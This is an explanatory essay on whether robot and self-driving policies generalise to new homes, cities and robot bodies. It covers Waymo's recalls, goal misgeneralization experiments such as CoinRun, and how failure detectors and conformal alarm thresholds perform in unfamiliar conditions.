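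*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site GeekPark, says the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. It also reports criticism from Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems. He said the results prove that imitation learning can't generalise, since a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. That standard seems too strict. A policy that succeeds in more than half its trials in unfamiliar homes has generalised to some extent, even if it isn't ready to sell.

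Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work needs reliability as well as generalization. This is a stronger objection, because somebody has to check on a robot that fails 44% of the time. Sunday reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). Each attempt involved only one garment, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. At 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, but Sunday's robot might not do as well with Figure's towels in Figure's 30 homes.

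Figure's 56% is also far higher than any result in RoboColosseum's Open Track. But Figure chose three chores and trained for them, while the Open Track's operators made up a new task for every comparison.

### Waymo's entry into new cities

Self-driving cars have a much longer record than household robots. Driving is a single domain, so it mainly tests whether a policy can handle new places and conditions, not new kinds of task. Waymo (2026) says its cars have driven more than 400 million kilometres without a human driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they cover only cities where it had already prepared to operate.

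In Toronto, that preparation began in October 2026 with people driving Waymo's cars manually. Waymo is also making high-definition maps of the streets and will test the system with trained specialists behind the wheel. It aims to carry its first passengers in 2028. Some of that time presumably goes on depots, staff and permits, so it doesn't show how long the software needs to adapt. Waymo planned the same first steps in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

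The last stages can go faster. In July 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By early September, Waymo was opening to the public in three of those cities, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its existing service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

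Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that one driving system can work in many cities after local preparation, but it provides little evidence of how the cars would do without it. The British company Wayve aims to avoid much of this preparation by training a single model to drive in cities that are not in its training data. To compare the two approaches, we would need to know how far Wayve's cars drove in each new city and how often a safety driver took over.

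### What the recall records add

Recall records are useful because they describe conditions that Waymo's preparation did not cover. In the United States, companies file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that the recall covered both generations of Waymo's driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. TTNews reports that Waymo paused its service in the city and limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

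Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had operated in both cities for years, so a familiar city can still present conditions that the system can't handle, and a detailed map is of limited help with a recently closed lane.

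*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 similar incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In one case, police cars were driving slowly across the freeway to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake them. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped offering freeway trips nationwide.

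The resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. A second recall, issued the same day, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had already fixed one of the two problems but was still working on the other.

None of the 11 incidents caused a collision, so they don't affect Waymo's crash statistics. We also can't calculate how often the cars fail at closed lanes without knowing how many they met in those weeks. Eleven failures would be about 0.1% of 10,000 closures but 11% of 100.

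School buses are a different case because they are common. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car in September 2025 that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software that November. According to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, NHTSA began examining a year later whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The update may not have covered every situation in which a car encounters a school bus. But the number of reports could have risen even if each car was improving, because Waymo had more cars on the road by then and people may have been watching them more closely.

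Recall reports describe what a car did but not what its training data contained, so they can't prove that missing data caused a failure. They do show that in both the flood and freeway cases, Waymo's first step was to keep its cars away from the dangerous conditions. This is sensible, but the fleet's safety record then covers only the conditions in which Waymo still lets it drive.

### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

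Helix 2.5 and Waymo both moved familiar hardware to new places, while Dream Labs, a start-up founded by the team behind DreamZero, says its model works on new hardware. DreamZero needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces Dream-1, a world action model that the company says can control a robot with no data from that robot. That would include a robot bought last week, a case that π0.7's tests did not cover.

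Dream Labs presents its evidence mainly as video clips. The clips include up to five "picked" attempts with each of 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation. Others show real robots, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Beta testers at 12 sites, from Paris to Kuala Lumpur, also supplied clips of robots folding a box, stacking cups or lifting a test tube from a rack. The testers' rooms and equipment add variety that would be hard to reproduce in a single laboratory.

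The clips show that Dream-1 did these things at least once, but not how often it succeeds. A policy that works one time in ten would still produce five good clips in about 50 attempts. Dream Labs' list of tasks also leaves out the failures, because it includes only tasks that Dream-1 "was able to do".

Dream Labs limits its claim about Dream-1 to "many" robots with two arms and parallel grippers, and describes the results as early signs of generalization to new bodies. Success with these robots is little evidence of how the model would control a hand with fingers, a suction cup or a single arm. Anyone with a suitable robot can rent the model from $3 an hour, so outsiders could run the same tasks repeatedly and publish every result.

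### HomeBody in an unfamiliar kitchen

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, take a different approach to unfamiliar places. Their system, developed at Stanford and Caltech, lets GPT-6 Astra direct a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra doesn't control the joints directly. It chooses among skills the robot already has, such as walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down and opening a drawer. Before the robot can tidy a new kitchen, it has to learn the layout:

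1. The robot explores the room and records it with cameras and a laser scanner. Astra chooses where it should go for useful views.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. This lets it plan around objects that the robot's cameras can't currently see.
3. A person gives an instruction, and Astra calls one skill at a time. It receives the result of each skill, so it can change its plan if one fails.

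In one demonstration, a person asked for medicine and told the robot to throw out a bad carton. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used stored images to find the right drawer. The robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away. In another demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen and threw out spoiled milk and juice.

Huh and colleagues did not train any network on data from this kitchen. The result is a useful example of what a frontier agent can do when it doesn't have to work out each movement, which Astra has struggled to do in other tests. But two jobs in one kitchen are too few to establish a success rate, and the approach can only do jobs that its skills cover. Better planning would not let it open a cupboard with a latch that none of its skills can handle.

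### How much local data and human help each system uses

HomeBody and Waymo both map a place before working in it. The HomeBody robot maps one room by itself, while Waymo sends people to drive around a city. HomeBody's simulated kitchen and Waymo's street map can both be used without changing a network's weights, so HomeBody can work without local training and still depend heavily on local data.

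| System | Preparation for the new place or robot | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | No data from the test homes, but fine-tuning for each chore elsewhere | Step in if a trial becomes unsafe |
| Waymo | Manual driving, detailed maps and local tests | Supervise from the driver's seat until Waymo judges the system ready |
| Dream-1 | No training data from the new robot | Connect the robot to the service |
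| HomeBody | A scan and simulated copy of the room | Give the instruction |

Companies that sell or deploy robots often rely on other kinds of help. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X. Its owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This could make NEO useful before its policy is reliable, but a chore completed with this help is not evidence that the policy can do it alone.

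A factory can also adapt its surroundings to the robot. BMW says an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at its plant in South Carolina. The robot averaged about 72 parts an hour and ran for much longer than in any laboratory trial. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the pilot, and the robot repeated one job in one building.

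Remote help affects the cost of a robot as well as the evidence about its policy. If a robot needs six minutes of a remote expert's time for every hour of work, one expert can serve at most ten robots, and fewer if several need help at once. A company's field reports would be much more informative if they included how many jobs its robots attempted, how many they finished alone, and how many minutes of human help they needed.

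## How policies fail outside their data and whether the failure can be detected

A remote expert who looks after ten robots can't watch them all at once, so each robot needs a way to alert the expert before a job goes wrong. How well this works depends partly on how the policy fails. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the table-clearing arm might fumble plates, freeze, or close its gripper on air. Or it might move competently but do the wrong job, such as throwing away leftovers that the family meant to keep.

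Researchers call it "goal misgeneralization" when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this may be more dangerous than a failure of competence, because an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

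Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

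The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout. As with the green lamp and the levers, the training data fitted two rules, and the agent learned the unintended one.

A low score alone can't show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that keeps falling into pits also misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores its agents on the suspected wrong goal. In CoinRun, this would mean counting how often the agent reaches the right-hand end of the level.

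Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

A little variety in training isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call this choice a mistake.

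### Competent mistakes in current robot policies

These agents were small networks, each trained on one game. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test on large robot policies in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They took a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, changed the scene or the instruction in 381 trials, and recorded what the arm did as well as whether it succeeded.

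In 69% of the trials, the arm carried out a behaviour from its training, usually the original task but sometimes another task or a mixture. In 27% it did what the new situation required, or nearly did. Its movements became incoherent in only 4%. The share of trials with trained behaviour rises to 87% if we exclude those where the change was so small that the old behaviour could still be right. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly.

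When told to put a plate on a cabinet, π0.5 could instead put a bowl there, as it had in training, with a clean grasp. It was still using its cameras, since the arm followed an object that the researchers moved by 10 centimetres. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm went for whichever object was now near the usual spot in all nine trials. Changing the instruction often set off a different familiar task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a memorised kind of movement, and the cameras only help the arm carry it out.

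Further evidence came from replacing part of the network's internal state with the state for another task. With the replacement, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without it. The replaced state therefore affects which object the arm moves toward, but it wasn't enough to make the arm complete the other task in any trial.

Both models had been fine-tuned on narrow demonstrations, in which each instruction nearly always went with the same movement. On a real UR5e arm, recording the same instruction in scenes that need different movements raised success at new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40, with the number of demonstrations held at 400. The scenes also have to look different from one another. In simulation, mirroring scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the images too similar, and success on the original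 tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Robot policies also become less competent when their inputs are unfamiliar. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that, with such inputs, they often moved towards a sensible goal but executed the movement badly. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a study of software that supervises robot policies, the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in 19%.

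### What a failure detector measures

A failure detector computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors use one of three kinds of score.

A failure detector can read the policy's internal features, which are the numbers inside the network just before it produces an action. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on these features from successful and failed runs. One version adds a number between 0 and 1 to a running total at every step, with larger numbers when the features resemble those of past failures.

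A detector can also look for disagreement between plans. A policy such as π0.7 makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, so the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the old plan went left around a glass and the new one goes right, the policy may be in trouble. Some methods sample many plans at each step to measure this more precisely, which is slow. One such method took 1.45 seconds per step in tests by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*

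Xu and colleagues prefer to measure how unfamiliar the input is. Their best score, logpZO, uses flow matching in reverse, training a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. The network turns familiar observations into ordinary noise, but its output for unfamiliar ones tends to contain numbers that are too large. The score is the sum of the squares of the output numbers and takes about 0.04 seconds to compute.

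| Score | Does it need failed runs for training? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | Yes | A kind of failure absent from those runs |
| Disagreement between plans | No | A steady movement towards the wrong object |
| Novelty of the input | No | A new rule in a kitchen that looks familiar |

Harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth, can also cause false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines novelty in the policy's features with disagreement between successive plans. The two scores worked well on different tasks, and the method raises an alarm when either score does. This can increase false alarms, since two detectors that each raise one in 5% of successful runs could together do so in up to 10%.

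Mistakes that a robot carries out competently are likely to be hard for all these methods to detect. An arm that wrongly puts the bowl on the cabinet moves smoothly, its successive plans agree, and the scene may look just like the training data. Gu and colleagues mostly show their detector catching missed grasps, slipping objects, and frozen or unstable arms.

An outside model that compares the video with the instruction might notice the wrong bowl. But *FailBench* (2026), which tested thirteen failure detectors, found that the same detector's scores varied with the source of the recordings. Developers of language-model agents can use a second model to grade each step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for step-by-step grading comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that such graders detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long job.

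### Setting the alarm threshold

If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps calling for help with jobs it would have finished. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold to limit these false alarms. In its simplest form, with a target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Engineers run the policy until they have 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, and note the highest score in each.
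2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They compute (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95 and use the 95th smallest score as the threshold. (If the result isn't a whole number, they round up.)
4. In use, the robot raises an alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

This works because, if the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds however good or bad the score is, and whatever its distribution.

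Very small samples can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the rule sets the alarm threshold at the largest of the 19 scores, as *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does. With five runs, even a threshold at the largest score only limits false alarms to one in six.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With the set they have, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The rule limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% target and catch only 5% of failures.

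### Why the guarantee weakens in a new domain

The argument about the ranking holds only if the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as their scores having the same joint distribution in any order. Runs from one kitchen on ordinary days roughly satisfy this condition, but a run from a different kitchen may not.

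Suppose the threshold is 8, and the patterned tiles in a new kitchen add 3 to every score without making the job harder. Every success that would have scored above 5 now sets off the alarm. If 40% of successes would have scored above 5, the false-alarm rate is 40% instead of 5%. A change could also lower the scores of failed runs, so the robot could fail without setting off the alarm.

Xu and colleagues saw the first of these problems on real robots. They set the detectors' thresholds using familiar conditions, then started the robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby, or with a towel of a new colour. Some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but a person called to help would have found a robot about to finish. Thresholds set with successful runs from the new conditions worked better. In simulation,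 a bumped camera caused much less trouble.

The problem is worse on a new task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each task, as is common, but this can't be done for a task nobody has run. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

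Engineers can raise the threshold to allow for a moderate shift. According to *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), this preserves the guarantee if they can put an upper limit on how far the new conditions differ from the old. They usually don't know that limit for a new domain, just as they can't calculate the domain's error bound without correct labels.

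### How well detectors work on unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues compared many detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. They adapted the detector logpZO to use the policy's internal features and to learn from failures as well as successes.

| AUC (%) | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
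|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| logpZO, adapted | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 | 45.2 | 38.0 |

Detecting failures on unseen tasks is probably harder than the simulation results suggest. In the LIBERO tests, the "unseen" tasks were new to the detector, but the policies had been trained on that benchmark. The real-robot test is closer to a new domain, because the team collected no demonstrations of its 13 tasks for the policy. SAFE was the best method in that test, but its AUC fell from 86.8% to 64.2%, which is better than guessing but far too low to rely on alone.

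Xu and colleagues tested policies that each did one job. The tests changed the camera, the towel or the objects nearby, but didn't include unseen tasks. They report a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score in each case, chosen afterwards.

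*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improved the failure detector SAFE by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real robot controlled by π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But most of those runs failed, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always raising the alarm.

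### Detectors that keep learning

A detector could also learn from the new domain while the robot works there. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the detector fixed and refits its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. The paper tests this on 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, in which the task and the policy's weights changed without warning. After the change, a fixed detector's AUC fell from 62% to 53.6%, while the learning detector reached 65.6%.

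In the first ten runs after the change, when the job was newest, the learning detector did no better than the fixed one. Both scored 53%. By runs 21 to 30, the learning detector had reached 71%. Before the change, it did worse than the fixed detector (56% against 62%). It also needs someone to report how every run ended.

Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the threshold τ after each successful run:

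τ ← τ + 0.05 × (F − 0.1)

F is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and 0.1 is the target rate. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. This keeps the long-run false-alarm rate close to the target even if conditions keep changing. But after N successes, the rate is only guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target. After 20 successes that margin is over 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. It becomes useful after about a thousand, when it is about 2 percentage points.

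In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 8–9% overall but rose to 19–37% when the lighting and objects changed together. The real data included only five calibration runs for each change, too few to test the 10% target.

### What the robot does after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm. It is often safe for a robot arm above a table, but less safe for a robot pouring hot water or a car in fast traffic. The alarm also has to come early enough to act on. *Body and Soul* cites one study in which alarms could arrive too late, and another in which researchers predicted failures early but none of four interventions reliably improved success. The paper also concludes from its own analysis that recovery is the bottleneck.

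Asking a person for help can prevent a failure, but it takes up that person's time. Suppose a table-clearing arm fails in 10% of 1,000 jobs in familiar kitchens, and its detector catches 60% of the failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. A person gets 105 calls, 45 of them needless, and the arm fails 40 times without warning. Suppose that in unfamiliar kitchens the arm fails half the time and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, while the detector still catches 60% of failures. The person gets 450 calls, and 200 jobs fail without warning. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting how often people intervene alongside the success rate, which would show this demand on people's time.

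Some requests for help take less effort to answer than others. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot can ask a short question, such as which cup the person means, and asks someone to steer it only if none of its possible movements would do the job. Such a question could also prevent a competent mistake, provided the robot recognises that the instruction is unclear.

A policy can also learn when to ask for information, but what it learns may not carry over to new cases. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and ask for any missing values. It still asked questions when nothing was missing.

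Collecting local data deals with the cause, but it requires the work that a zero-shot policy was meant to avoid. If the arm succeeds half the time in a new canteen, engineers need about 200 attempts to get 99 successful runs for calibration, and the failures have to be cleaned up. They might do better to record 100 demonstrations and fine-tune the policy, since policies in RoboColosseum often did well after that much training. But fine-tuning changes the policy's internal features, so the detector would need recalibrating.

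### Whether it is enough for a policy to know its limits

Some people argue, with some justification, that a policy needn't work everywhere if it can tell when it is likely to fail. Predicting failure is a yes-or-no judgement, which can be much easier than finding the right movement. In the lever room, a robot that had never seen a red lamp couldn't know which lever to pull, but a novelty detector could flag the lamp, and the robot could ask for help.

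A novelty detector that checks a robot's camera images can catch a change only if it is visible. If a canteen starts putting glass in its own crate, the images stay the same and the detector misses the new rule. A robot could avoid some surprises by refusing every job that looks unfamiliar, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off certain roads, but then it isn't working in the new domain. To be both useful and safe there, the robot needs a detector that can separate harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. The detector must also generalize to do this, and it usually has less training data than the policy.

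The argument for relying on an imperfect failure detector is strongest where failures are clumsy, develop slowly and do little damage, and where somebody is nearby. A laundry robot that drops towels could reasonably work with such a detector. A robot that sorts medicines could move smoothly while putting a packet in the wrong drawer, and there is little reason to expect current detectors to raise an alarm. A person should check every packet until the robot's owners have tested it on enough local jobs.
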